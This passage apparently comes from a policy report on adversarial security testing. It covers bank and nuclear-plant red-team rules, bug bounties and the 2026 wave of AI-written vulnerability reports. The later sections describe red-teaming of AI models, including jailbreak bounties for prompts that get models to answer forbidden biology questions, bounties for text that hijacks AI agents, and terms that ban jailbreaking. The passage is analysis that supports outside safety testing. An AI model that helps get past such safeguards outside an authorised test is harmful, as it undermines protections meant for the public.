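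AFME argued that the largest banks should be allowed to use internal testers because they have built up scarce expertise, while DORA would make outside testers harder to find and more expensive. It also said that banning these banks from using their own testers turned the exercise into an enforcement tool. That doesn't follow, because banks can learn just as easily from an outsider's findings. AFME's better argument was that the banks could address concerns about independence by bringing in outsiders periodically, as other firms must do for every third test. The authorities could not have lifted the ban, because it is in DORA itself.

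The two associations' argument about scope is stronger. In a fixed amount of time, intelligence analysts and testers will study each function less closely if they have to cover ten than if they have to cover two. But depth is useful only if the test covers the right functions, and the bank may prefer those it has already secured. The regulation deals with this by listing what the bank must consider, including how much other firms depend on a function, and by requiring the authority to approve the bank's choice.

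FIA wanted authorities to waive purple teaming when the attack had found few weaknesses, arguing that a mature firm would gain little from it. But a test may find few weaknesses because the defences are good or because the attackers were unlucky, slow or unimaginative. Purple teaming, in which attackers and defenders work through the untried routes together, is one of the few ways to tell which.

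FIA also counted ten points in the draft at which a firm would need the authority's approval, and both associations warned that waiting for answers could stall a test already under way. If defenders notice the testers on a Friday night, for example, the control team may have only minutes to stop the defenders from raising a wider alarm. The associations proposed agreeing the conditions in advance and then letting the control team decide. The final text still requires the authority's test managers to approve the measures that keep a detected test going. The industry seems to have been right on this point, since a test that loses its secrecy is also less useful to the regulator.

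Both associations also asked authorities to delay tests that involve outside suppliers, or several firms at once, until there was better guidance. A cloud company might object to part of the plan after the authority had approved it, and everyone would have to renegotiate. The client may lack the power to authorise the whole test, as at the Iowa courthouse. The regulation keeps such tests but requires each firm to assess its own risks.

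### What the tests find

Results of individual tests are secret, but the Bank of England publishes an anonymised summary of CBEST results. The 2025 summary covers 13 assessments, in which testers used 469 successful tactics, about 36 per assessment. Many of the weaknesses were basic, such as poorly configured systems and weak control over passwords and access, even though these firms are among the most closely supervised in the country and know that such tests take place. The number of successful tactics can't show whether security is getting better or worse, because a more skilful team will also succeed more often.

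The firms also assessed their own threat intelligence, or how well they understand who might attack them, and scored above the target. These scores don't directly contradict the test results, since a bank can know a great deal about criminals and still leave a password in a shared folder. But they suggest that a supervisor who relied only on self-assessments would think the firms were more secure than they are.

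### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

American nuclear plants have a longer history of compulsory testing, and their owners have contested many of the same points. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began staging mock attacks in 1991. By its count, the exercises of the 1990s exposed significant weaknesses at nearly half of the plants tested. Real attackers could have used such weaknesses to damage the reactor core.

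The plants performed badly in the exercises even though the conditions favoured them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the programme in *Oversight of Security at Commercial Nuclear Power Plants Needs to Be Strengthened* (2003). It found that the exercises were infrequent, that plants had added guards or barriers for them, and that the attackers had no training in terrorist tactics and carried unrealistic weapons, including rubber guns. Passing therefore showed only that a plant could defeat amateur attackers when it had prepared for them.

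In 1998 the NRC cancelled the programme, then restored it within months after press coverage and objections from its own staff. The industry proposed that operators run their own exercises while the NRC observed. A pilot was due to start in 2001, but after the attacks of 11 September the NRC set the idea aside and later introduced tougher exercises of its own.

In 2004 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, chose the security company Wackenhut to supply trained attackers for those exercises. Wackenhut also supplied the guards at about half of the plants. If its attackers won at one of those plants, they would embarrass a customer, and Wackenhut might lose a contract. GAO told Congress that September that the arrangement raised questions about the attackers' independence. The NRC replied in effect that it controlled the exercises, since its staff planned the attacks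 and judged the results, and that attackers did not take part at the plants where they worked as guards.

There was already evidence that such a conflict could matter. In January 2004 the Energy Department's inspector general reported on a test held the previous summer at Y-12, a nuclear weapons site in Tennessee where Wackenhut provided the guards. Two of the defenders had seen computer simulations of the attacks beforehand, and the inspector general judged the results tainted and unreliable. The case shows how easily advance knowledge can spoil a test in a way that can't be detected from the score, though it doesn't prove that anyone cheated at a power plant, because this was a different programme under a different department.

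A 2005 law required the NRC to hold exercises at least every three years and to reduce conflicts of interest that could influence them. GAO reported in 2006 that the exercises had improved, but it also found that the industry could still influence the outcome through the official definition of the attacking force that each plant must be able to defeat. The definition sets the force's size and weapons, and after operators objected, the NRC left out some weapons its staff had proposed. GAO said this created the appearance that the regulator had considered what plants could reasonably afford to defend against instead of what terrorists might bring. Clearing houses gained similar influence in 2016, when their own analysis became the basis for the scope of their tests.

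The NRC's recent decision to hand the exercises over to operators revives much of the plan it set aside in 2001. Operators know their plants well and could perhaps practise more often. But the 1990s exercises revealed serious weaknesses even with the regulator in charge, and an operator that plans both the attack and the defence has an obvious reason to choose an attack it can handle.

### Does it matter who chooses the auditor?

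Nobody knows how much a conflict of interest changed the results in any of these cases, because nobody ran the same tests with more independent testers. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and colleagues report a similar comparison for pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Some factories in Gujarat had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing the client. Researchers working with the regulator randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat to a new system for two years. The others continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

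Under the new system, each factory got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a common pool. The fee was high enough to pay for a proper audit. Independent engineers then visited a random sample of factories and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot from chimneys, when the true figure was 59%. A suspicious number of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some auditors worked under both systems and were more truthful under the new one, which suggests that the incentives mattered more than the honesty of individual auditors.

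The factories' emissions were also 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of factories under the old system. If pollution levels followed a bell curve, this would move an average factory from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. The overall reduction was modest, but the worst polluters made the largest cuts, presumably because their operators had the most to fear from a regulator with accurate readings.

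The trial is unusually strong evidence that auditors report more honestly when the client does not choose or pay them and someone checks their work. It cannot show which change mattered most, because factories in the new system got random assignment, central payment and rechecks together. If the rechecks accounted for most of the improvement, a regulator could simply repeat some of the audits and let firms keep choosing their auditors. The study also covered only one industrial region, and the effect on pollution depended on a regulator that could punish violators.

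Applying the result to adversarial testing is harder because two honest red teams can attack the same bank and find different flaws, whereas two engineers who measure the same chimney should get similar numbers. So a recheck that finds something new doesn't prove that the first team was lazy or dishonest. A regulator could still compare testers over many assignments and look for those who consistently find less than others. Random assignment would also need a pool of qualified teams that any firm could safely admit to its systems, and AFME was already warning of a shortage. Paying testers from a common fund looks easier to copy, since it wouldn't require more teams. A bank, or an AI developer that picks its own evaluators, could still object to a team on security grounds, but the team would no longer have to please it as a customer.

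## What made organisations start inviting testers?

In September 1995 two graduate students at Berkeley, Ian Goldberg and David Wagner, showed that they could break the encryption in Netscape's web browser. Three weeks later, without an order from any regulator, Netscape launched the first well-known bug bounty. It offered outsiders cash for finding serious security flaws in the test version of its next browser and merchandise for lesser ones.

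Few companies followed over the next 15 years. Mozilla, which inherited Netscape's code, began paying $500 per flaw in 2004. Google started paying for flaws in its Chrome browser in January 2010 and in its websites that November. Facebook followed in 2011, and Microsoft in 2013, after years of refusing to pay. In 2016 the US Defense Department invited hackers to attack some of its websites.

### What changed the calculation

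By the time Google joined, researchers who found flaws could already sell them elsewhere. The security company iDefense began buying flaws in 2002, and the Zero Day Initiative, owned by a maker of network defences, followed in 2005. Both reported the flaws to the software's maker. Some governments paid more and did not tell the maker. Charlie Miller, a former employee of the US National Security Agency, wrote in 2007 that he had sold a flaw in Linux software to the US government for $50,000. In 2009 he and two other researchers announced "no more free bugs", meaning that they would stop reporting flaws to software makers without payment.

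Makers rarely have to outbid these buyers, because many researchers would rather see a flaw repaired, and most lack the contacts needed to sell to a government. But it became harder for makers to justify paying nothing. In 2015 a broker called Zerodium offered $1 million for a way to break into iPhones remotely. Apple had no bounty programme at the time, but launched an invitation-only one the following year with a top reward of $200,000.

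Paying also gave makers some control over when researchers reported flaws. Microsoft noticed that researchers held back flaws in test versions of its browser until the finished product came out, because brokers paid only for flaws in software already in use. In 2013 it therefore offered rewards for flaws in the preview of Internet Explorer 11. It paid out about $28,000 and could repair the flaws before most customers had the browser.

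The earlier inequality shows why a company may buy a test when an outsider could publish a flaw before it is repaired. The portal company expected to lose 6 (in millions of pounds) from an unrepaired flaw. If a test found the flaw, the company would lose 5, made up of 2 for the repair and 3 from the finding becoming known. The test was therefore worth 0.3 × (6 − 5) = 0.3, less than its fee of 0.5. Suppose there is an even chance that an outsider will find the flaw and publish it before the company can repair it, and that publication would cost the company 8 instead of 3. Without a test, a flaw now costs the company 0.5 × (2 + 8) + 0.5 × 6 = 8 on average. With a test it still costs 5, so the test is worth 0.3 × (8 − 5) = 0.9 and the company buys it. If the outsider's publication would cost only 3, the test would be worth just 0.15, and the company would do better to wait for the outsider to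 find the flaw for free.

Bounties also looked cheap. The Defense Department's trial, Hack the Pentagon, opened five public websites to more than 1,400 registered and vetted people for less than a month. They reported 138 valid flaws. The trial cost about $150,000, and the defence secretary, Ash Carter, estimated that hiring a firm to do the same work would have cost over $1 million. Carter was promoting the scheme, so his estimate may be too high, but the trial would still have been much cheaper if a firm had charged half that.

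The Pentagon's example probably mattered more than the money it saved, because a bank's lawyers could no longer easily argue that inviting hackers was reckless in itself. Later that year the department published a vulnerability disclosure policy (VDP), which let anyone report flaws in its public websites at any time. Some companies also found that a bounty helped them sell. Nextcloud, a German maker of file-sharing software, presented its bounty as a competitive advantage and as protection against breaches of European data-protection law.

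### What the money buys

An early study of bounties, by Matthew Finifter, Devdatta Akhawe and David Wagner (one of the two students who had embarrassed Netscape), covered about three years of payments for flaws in Chrome and Firefox. Google paid roughly $580,000 for 501 flaws, and Mozilla paid about $570,000 for 190. Each programme cost about as much as one security engineer and accounted for around a quarter of the flaws repaired in its browser. Mozilla paid a flat $3,000 per flaw, while Google usually paid less but paid much more for exceptional work. Google's approach may have attracted more people, although the browsers also differed in ways that could affect the number of flaws.

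In *Hacking for Good* (2021), Kiran Sridhar and Ming Ng used data from HackerOne, the bounty platform, to estimate how the number of valid reports responds to the size of the reward. They put the elasticity at between 0.1 and 0.2, so doubling the reward would bring in only about 7% to 15% more valid reports. A company's revenue and fame also made little difference. This is good news for small organisations that cannot match Google's rewards. However, the estimate counts all valid reports alike, and higher rewards might still attract the few people who can find the worst flaws.

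Sridhar and Ng also found that finance, retail and healthcare companies tended to receive fewer valid reports than other companies. Many large companies were slow to invite reports at all. In 2018, HackerOne could find no public disclosure policy for 93% of the world's 2,000 largest listed companies. HackerOne sells disclosure programmes and had an interest in a dramatic figure, but a policy its staff couldn't find would be little use to a patient trying to report a flaw.

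### Connected devices and the British rules

The longest series of measurements covers makers of connected consumer products, such as cameras, speakers and door locks. Since 2018, Copper Horse, a British security consultancy, has checked whether makers of popular products give researchers a public way to report a flaw. *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT* (Panesar, Neve and colleagues, 2026) gives these results.

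| Year | Makers with a reporting channel |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 9.7% |
| 2019 | 13.3% |
| 2020 | 18.9% |
| 2021 | 21.6% |
| 2022 | 27.1% |
| 2023 | 24.0% |
| 2024 | 35.6% |
| 2025 | 40.5% (199 of 491) |

The sample changes every year as makers leave the market and researchers add new ones. The share dipped in 2023, when they greatly expanded the list. In 2025 they removed 35 makers and added 68, of which only 16 (23.5%) had a channel. The published counts imply that hardly any of the 35 removed makers had one, so removing them raised the share by about three percentage points. Makers that stayed on the list raised it by nearly five points by adopting policies, and the new ones lowered it by nearly three. Changes to the list can therefore account for much of the change in the share in any one year.

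Adoption also varies widely by product. Seven of the eight television makers had a channel in 2025, as did 81% of makers of Wi-Fi and networking equipment. The share was 33% among makers of home security products and lowest, at 20%, in health, fitness and wellbeing. In a separate sample of companies that sell connected equipment to businesses, 44 of 48 had a policy, probably because business customers are more likely to ask about security.

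Since 29 April 2024, rules under Britain's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act have required makers of connected consumer products to publish a contact for reports of security flaws, and to say when people who report them will receive an acknowledgement and updates. The rules do not require makers to pay for reports, to promise not to sue, or to let finders publish.

Copper Horse's stricter test follows these rules and requires both a policy and some information on timing. In 2025, 136 makers (27.7%) passed, up from 97 the year before. The share had already more than doubled in 2024, the year the rules took effect, and some of the new policies name the British law, so the law probably had an effect. The 27.7% is not a compliance rate, though, because the sample is global and some of the makers may not sell in Britain.

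A check of popular products at large retailers comes closer to measuring compliance. In the British shops, the share of makers with a channel rose from 73% in 2024 to 86% in 2025. But it also rose from 61% to 78% in other European shops, and from 45% to 77% in American ones, where no equivalent law applied. A policy written for British customers usually goes on a website that anyone can read, so the British rules may have raised the American figure too. The researchers also capped each shop at 15 makers in 2025, after counting 29 at Walmart the year before, and a shorter list of bestsellers probably contains more well-known brands. The clearest sign of weak enforcement is on Amazon's British site, where 6 of the 15 makers had no channel more than a year after the law required one.

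A published policy can also be nearly useless. Panesar and colleagues found that some new adopters had put their policy in the legal section of their website, or on a page that could only be found with a search engine. The kitchenware brand Tefal printed a web address for reports in its manuals, but by 2025 the link was dead. Peloton, which makes exercise bikes, responded to only 11% of reports within the times that HackerOne recommends.

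In 2018 a developer found that the City of York Council's recycling app exposed other users' personal data, and told the council through its advertised reporting programme. The council announced a breach by a third party and reported the developer to the police, who found no offence. It later called the developer's report "well intentioned". Whoever decided to call the police either did not know about the council's policy or did not understand it.

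### What happened when American agencies had to ask

The American government went further with its own departments. In September 2020 the cybersecurity agency CISA ordered every civilian agency of the executive branch to publish a VDP that would eventually cover all its internet-facing systems. Agencies also had to track reports until they were resolved and promise not to pursue legal action against people who followed the policy in good faith. They could ask finders to wait a reasonable time before publishing, but could not require them never to publish.

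Many agencies previously had no formal way to receive reports of security flaws from outsiders and no plan for handling them, according to CISA's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Platform Annual Report 2022* (2023). In July 2021 CISA opened a shared website where researchers could submit reports and a contractor would filter them. By the end of 2022, 40 agency programmes had joined, and the contractor had reviewed 4,091 reports and judged 1,330 valid. Agencies had fixed 1,119 of those flaws (84%), in an average of 38 days.

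An agency received about 3 reports (1 valid) in the quarter before joining the website and about 70 (16 valid) in the quarter after. This comparison measures the effect of joining the website, not of having a policy. The Department of Labor already had a policy and said that researchers had paid it hardly any attention until the department joined. So publishing a contact address may achieve little unless people who look for flaws know about it and expect someone to answer.

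The figures probably exaggerate the lasting effect, because researchers tend to rush to a new target and find the easy flaws first. The figures also don't measure how many flaws remain. Still, the 1,119 repaired flaws were on government systems before anyone reported them, and some were of types that criminals were known to exploit and that the agencies' scanners had missed.

The Department of Homeland Security also ran a bug bounty through the website. It invited 726 researchers to attack 13 systems and paid $329,900 for 235 flaws, 40 of them critical. That is about $1,400 per flaw, excluding staff time.

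### How a bounty can restrain testers

An organisation that invites testers also writes the rules they work under. In a private programme, it chooses who may take part, and other researchers may not know that the programme exists. HackerOne has reported that most of the bounty programmes it hosts are private. The terms can also forbid testers from publishing what they find, even after the organisation has fixed it.

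In 2019, Jonathan Leitschuh told the video-call company Zoom that a malicious website could put a Mac user into a call with the camera on. Zoom offered him a bounty through its private programme, but he turned it down because he would have had to give up the right to publish. He waited 90 days and published in July. Zoom at first defended the feature behind the flaw, then removed it the next day. If he had accepted the bounty, users might have waited much longer for a full fix.

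In 2016 two hackers stole data on 57 million Uber passengers and drivers and demanded money. Uber concealed the theft by paying them $100,000 through its bounty programme and having them sign non-disclosure agreements which falsely stated that they had taken no data. At the time, American regulators were already investigating an earlier breach at Uber. In 2022 a jury convicted its former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing that investigation and concealing a felony.

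Companies have good reasons for some of these restrictions. A new programme that opens to everyone may receive more reports than its staff can read, so starting with 50 invited researchers is sensible. A bank may want to know who is attacking its live systems. A maker of door locks may need to keep a flaw secret for months while it gets an update to customers. Some limits on scope, such as Nextcloud's ban on extracting user data, also protect users.

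None of these reasons justifies permanent silence about a flaw that the company has fixed. Nextcloud asks finders to wait until it has released a fix or 90 days have passed, which gives it a reason to hurry. With no deadline, a company can postpone the fix indefinitely while the finder, who may still be waiting for payment, keeps quiet. Public policies seem rarely to demand indefinite silence. Of the 199 device makers with a reporting channel, Panesar and colleagues found that 155 followed coordinated disclosure and only 6 explicitly ruled out publication. The terms of private programmes are much harder to count, because participants have often agreed not to discuss them.

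### The closures of 2026

In 2026 several well-known programmes stopped paying, and most of them blamed a flood of reports written with AI.

| Programme | What changed | Main reason given | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| curl | Bounty ended on 31 January | False reports, many written by AI | Reporting without pay |
| Internet Bug Bounty | New submissions paused on 27 March | Discovery had outpaced repair | Payment of claims already submitted |
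| Nextcloud | Payments suspended in April | AI-generated reports of no value | Reporting, repairs and public credit |
| TYPO3 | Bounty ended on 9 September | Budget spent and staff overloaded | Reporting, repairs and public credit |
| Google's open-source bounty | Product reports suspended on 1 October | Automated reports, mostly invalid | Google's other bounties |

The best-documented case is curl, a free program for transferring data that runs inside phones, cars, televisions and much other equipment. Its bounty began in 2019 and paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project and still leads it, reports in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) that its seven-person security team was receiving three or four reports a week in September 2025 and usually answered within an hour.

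In earlier years more than 15% of the reports had described real flaws, but in 2025 fewer than 5% did. In a minute or two, a language model can write a long, plausible account of a flaw that doesn't exist, and an expert may need hours to disprove it. Stenberg hoped that ending the payments would remove the incentive to send such reports.

It worked briefly. Reports fell sharply in February, but from about March they came back in greater numbers and with much higher quality. Stenberg's *The pressure* describes the team getting more than one a day by late spring, about double the 2025 rate. Many now described real but minor flaws, and the team had to fix each one, investigate its history and publish a notice. Stenberg's wife told him she was worried about his working hours. The team accepted no security reports in July and reopened on 3 August, according to the Russian-language news report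 *curl возобновляет приём отчётов об уязвимостях после месячного перерыва* (2026).

The return of the reports suggests money was not the main attraction, which fits the low elasticity Sridhar and Ng found. This was only one project, though, and AI models were getting better at finding flaws during the same months. Other programmes may have had more trouble with people chasing rewards. At Bugcrowd, another bounty platform, submissions more than quadrupled in three weeks in March, and most were false or low-quality, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*.

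The Internet Bug Bounty, a pooled fund that had paid for flaws in widely used free software since 2013, paused because of a different problem. HackerOne (2026) explained that AI had increased discovery so much that projects could not keep up with repairs. The fund had given 80% of each reward to the finder and 20% to the project that repaired the flaw. Node.js, which runs the server side of many websites, had relied on the fund since 2016 and stopped paying rewards too, according to its notice *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*.

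### Too busy to listen, or unwilling?

An organisation that doesn't want to hear about its flaws could use the flood of reports as an excuse. How it handles the reports it still receives helps to distinguish it from one that is overloaded. An overloaded team should welcome anything that saves it work, such as a tested repair or a volunteer to filter reports, while an unwilling one probably won't want such help and may also try to stop finders from taking their reports elsewhere.

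On this evidence curl was overloaded. It had long published the reports it rejected as well as those it accepted. It also worked for about a year with Aisle, a company that searches code with AI, and published Aisle's audit in October. The work had led to 35 published flaws, more than anyone else had found in curl, and *A curl audit by Aisle* (Stenberg, 2026) praises it without reservation. Aisle's staff had also written dozens of changes to the code, which most people who send reports don't do.

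TYPO3, a free system for running websites, also looks overloaded. It ended its bounty because the year's money had run out and several people often reported the same minor flaw, but it kept its reporting address open and invited researchers to join its security team. Node.js took a riskier course. Even before it lost its funding, it had stopped accepting HackerOne reports from people without a record of valid ones, as Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* explains. They can still contact the team through a chat channel. This rule filters out many worthless reports, but a similar one would also slow down the patient who found the hospital's portal flaw, since it would be her first report.

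Google is harder to excuse, because it paid out $17 million in bounties in 2025 and could afford more people to read reports. But its suspension was narrow. Google still accepted reports of attacks on the supply chain of its open-source software, and researchers could use its other bounties, according to *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026). Google expected to say more about a redesigned programme in the first quarter of 2027. The suspension looks like a decision about where to spend its engineers' time, though it would be more suspicious if the programme never came back.

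By the autumn, the number of small, real reports was a bigger problem for curl than false ones. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026* noted that for several days in October the project received about ten new reports a day, roughly 20 times the rate of a year earlier. Many came from AI models that had tried combinations of settings nobody was likely to use. The team could not ignore them, because someone else could then have the flaw entered in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

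curl responded by becoming more open. Since 26 October, it has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help check and repair them, while more serious ones stay private. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit the minor flaws, and says he sees no way to avoid it. The policy would be dangerous for a hospital portal, where even a flaw that exposes one record at a time could do a lot of harm before it is repaired.

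Even so, the team kept asking for tests. At the end of October, a member enrolled curl in a free scanning service run by the AI developer Anthropic. On 5 November the service sent the team 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email, all but one of them rated low. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), Stenberg called that a lot, but noted that the team had asked for it and that others with AI tools would probably have found the same flaws anyway.

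A bank or an insurer would have a weaker case for closing its reporting channel in the same circumstances. Most companies that build curl into their products pay nothing towards its upkeep, so its maintainers can't easily hire help. A bank can pay a platform to filter reports, as CISA did for agencies that had too few staff to do it themselves.

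## How do AI developers treat researchers they did not invite?

The strongest AI models mostly run on their developers' own computers, so a tester needs an account to reach them, whereas anyone can download curl's code and attack it at home. An AI developer can shut out a tester by closing the account under its own terms of service, without a court order. The MBTA needed one in 2008 to silence three students for ten days. The Copyright Office gave developers' power to close accounts as one reason for refusing an exemption for AI research.

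### Losing an account

On 23 October 2026 OpenAI closed the account of the security researcher @log4j, citing "Cyber Abuse". He had been using its models to examine the software in his own Samsung television, and had posted about the work two days earlier. He lost about $500 of credit with the account. Eleven days later OpenAI restored the account, apologised and said it had "incorrectly deactivated" his access, according to 凤凰网's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), a Chinese news report. An OpenAI researcher had already said publicly that the company never banned reverse engineering and that the line was hard to draw.

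@log4j was testing a television, not OpenAI's model, so this was a false alarm and not an attempt to suppress a finding. But he was well known and his complaint spread quickly, whereas a student with no followers might have waited longer.

A tester whose account is suspended has to contest the decision to get it back. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to individual users outside the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area, let a suspended user appeal to the support team. If that fails, the user can try a small claims court or, after up to 60 days of informal talks, private arbitration. OpenAI caps its liability at the greater of $100 or the user's fees for the previous year, so few people would find it worth hiring a lawyer.

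The account may also matter far more to a researcher than the test that put it at risk, because they often use it for the rest of their work. Anthropic forbids banned users from returning through a different account.

A developer can also leave access open but change the model. In June 2026 Anthropic dropped covert limits on the capabilities of its model Claude Fable 5 after AI researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage", as Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. A tester who doesn't know about such a limit may mistake a deliberate restriction for a weakness of the model, or overestimate how safe the model would be without it.

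### What the terms forbid

OpenAI has the bluntest rule. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards", along with weapons development and gambling. OpenAI may grant exceptions to particular partners. The same document permits "model evaluation and benchmarking", so a researcher who checks whether a model gives worse medical advice to patients with foreign names could be doing permitted evaluation or forbidden safety testing.

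Researchers can publish a paper about a safety flaw in OpenAI's products more easily than they can do the testing for it. In its undated *Sharing & publication policy*, which still refers to GPT-3, OpenAI calls it important for "the broader world" to evaluate its products and welcomes papers on their weaknesses. It adds that it may take "appropriate actions" to protect users when a paper concerns security or misuse.

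Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids jailbreaking "without prior authorization from Anthropic". ConductAtlas, which analyses companies' terms, dates the current version to 12 November 2026. Anthropic may warn users, slow down their access, or suspend or ban them. Its consumer terms forbid conduct that Anthropic reasonably believes exposes it to "detriment of any type, including reputational harms". Read literally, this clause covers an accurate article about an embarrassing flaw. Anthropic would be unwise to use it that way, given how much attention the MBTA drew to its fare cards, but a cautious university lawyer might still advise a researcher to drop the project.

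Google's general terms of service of May 2024 banned jailbreaking too, except by participants in Google's own safety and bug-testing programmes. X, the social network that carries xAI's chatbot Grok, had no explicit rule against it until new terms took effect on 15 January 2026. The new terms ban attempts to bypass X's controls, including through "jailbreaking", according to CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone*.

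Meta had less control over testers in 2024, because anyone who accepted its licence could download its Llama 2 model and attack it on their own machine. The licence ended for anyone who brought an intellectual-property lawsuit over the model or its output, but Meta could not stop a tester by closing an account. This was one reason much of the outside testing at the time focused on Llama.

In July 2026, Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* reported that security researchers were leaving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for open ones, some of them Chinese. These researchers mostly wanted a tool for their work and were not studying the models themselves. But if people who test models make the same choice, outsiders will learn most about the models whose owners cannot ban testers, and less about those that more people use.

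### The 2024 proposal for a safe harbour

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (March 2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked AI developers to protect outsiders who test models in good faith. They compared the policies that seven developers had at the time. An open letter supporting the proposal gathered over 350 signatures.

| Developer | Safe harbour | Explained how it enforced its rules | Gave users some reason for a block | Offered an appeal |
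|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research and academic work on model safety | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google | None | No | Yes | No |
| Anthropic | Security research, at its sole discretion | Yes | No | No |
| Meta | Security research, at its sole discretion | No | No | No |
| Inflection | None | No | Yes | Yes |
| Midjourney | None | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | Partial: stress-testing allowed if the tester reported harmful output | No | No | No |

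OpenAI added the words about model safety after reading an early draft, so the proposal had some effect before anyone published it.

It asked for two kinds of protection. The legal one was a promise not to sue or threaten anyone who followed the company's disclosure policy. The company would treat the research as authorised under the CFAA, make no claim under the DMCA, and waive any of its terms that forbade the work. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would state that the research was done in good faith. The company could not be the only judge of good faith, because researchers cannot rely much on a promise that the company can withdraw at will.

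Under the technical protection, the company would try not to penalise researchers' accounts, would offer a transparent appeal, and would restore access if it had suspended someone for good-faith work. It would also promise not to block research merely because the results might harm its interests. In return, researchers would stay within scope, avoid other people's data, report flaws promptly and keep the details secret for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

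Longpre and colleagues knew of account suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, suspended people most often. It repeatedly suspended the artist Reid Southen, who showed with the scientist Gary Marcus that the generator could reproduce copyrighted images. Southen received no warning and lost hundreds of dollars. Midjourney warned in its terms that if someone's infringement cost it money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

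This evidence proves that suspensions happened, but not that they were common. Southen co-wrote the proposal, which withheld most other details to protect the researchers, so outsiders cannot check whether any of them had broken a reasonable rule. The proposal also acknowledged that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax and that its own impressions came from people who had chosen to do such research. Those impressions therefore exclude anyone the terms had frightened off. In a talk also called *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre said that less prominent researchers feared losing their accounts and perhaps their chances of a job at the same companies. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, called this an implicit threat to ban people who demonstrate safety flaws.

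Lawsuits seem to have been a smaller danger. The nearest example in the proposal is the New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI, in which OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. OpenAI was defending itself against a well-funded opponent, but a researcher without a lawyer might reasonably worry about facing the same argument.

A year after the proposal, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside testers.

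### One flaw, several developers

The 2025 paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which Longpre also led, addressed what happens after a tester finds a flaw. A trick that works on one company's model often works on other companies' models, and on the products that deployers build with them. The paper proposed a standard report form, disclosure programmes that cover a broad range of AI flaws and include a safe harbour, and a shared centre that would pass each report to every company affected.

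Without such a centre, the finder has to report the flaw to each developer. Anthropic's former disclosure policy, which HackerOne hosted until Anthropic closed it to new reports in May 2026, asked anyone who found a flaw in several AI services to "submit separate reports to each affected organization". For five developers, that means five forms and five sets of rules on secrecy. If one developer agrees to publication after 30 days and another never agrees, the finder can't publish without going against the second developer's wishes. The policy did promise that Anthropic would never try to stop a finder from telling rival developers.

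A shared centre would also hold a collection of working attacks on flaws that nobody had yet fixed. Banks objected to giving regulators their full test reports for the same reason. The centre could reduce the risk by deleting each attack once the affected developers had confirmed receiving it.

### What developers pay for

Developers have adopted bounties more readily than safe harbours. In March 2026, OpenAI opened a public bounty for safety flaws that do not count as ordinary security holes (OpenAI, 2026). It covers text that hijacks another person's AI agent, harmful actions by OpenAI's own agents, leaks of its secrets, and ways around account restrictions. The top reward is $7,500, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

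OpenAI's bounty excludes jailbreaks, such as getting a model to use rude language. After what happened to curl, companies understandably don't want to pay for thousands of such reports. Google also excluded jailbreaks when it launched its own AI bounty in October 2025. OpenAI's rule for hijacked agents is more questionable, because it requires an attack to work at least half the time. An attack that works one time in twenty would not qualify, but a criminal who tried it on 1,000 people would succeed with about 50 of them.

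OpenAI pays for some jailbreaks, but in private. In August 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for a single prompt that made the model answer ten forbidden questions about biology and chemistry. In April 2026, the *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered the same sum for only five questions. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and doubled the reward to $50,000. The reward may have risen because such prompts are harder to find, or because OpenAI is more worried about them.

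OpenAI requires participants to apply and, if accepted, to sign a non-disclosure agreement. This secrecy is easier to defend than Zoom's attempt to silence Jonathan Leitschuh, because a prompt that helps someone make a biological weapon could do great harm if it became public. But OpenAI could safely publish how many testers succeeded and how long it took to respond. If the agreement covers those facts too, it protects the company's reputation as well as the public.

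Anthropic has paid for jailbreaks of safeguards it had not yet released. The Decoder's *Anthropic tests its "next-generation system for AI safety mitigations"* describes an early programme that offered rewards of up to $15,000, and Anthropic later ran the programme again with an updated system. Microsoft offered a similar bounty for the preview of Internet Explorer 11.

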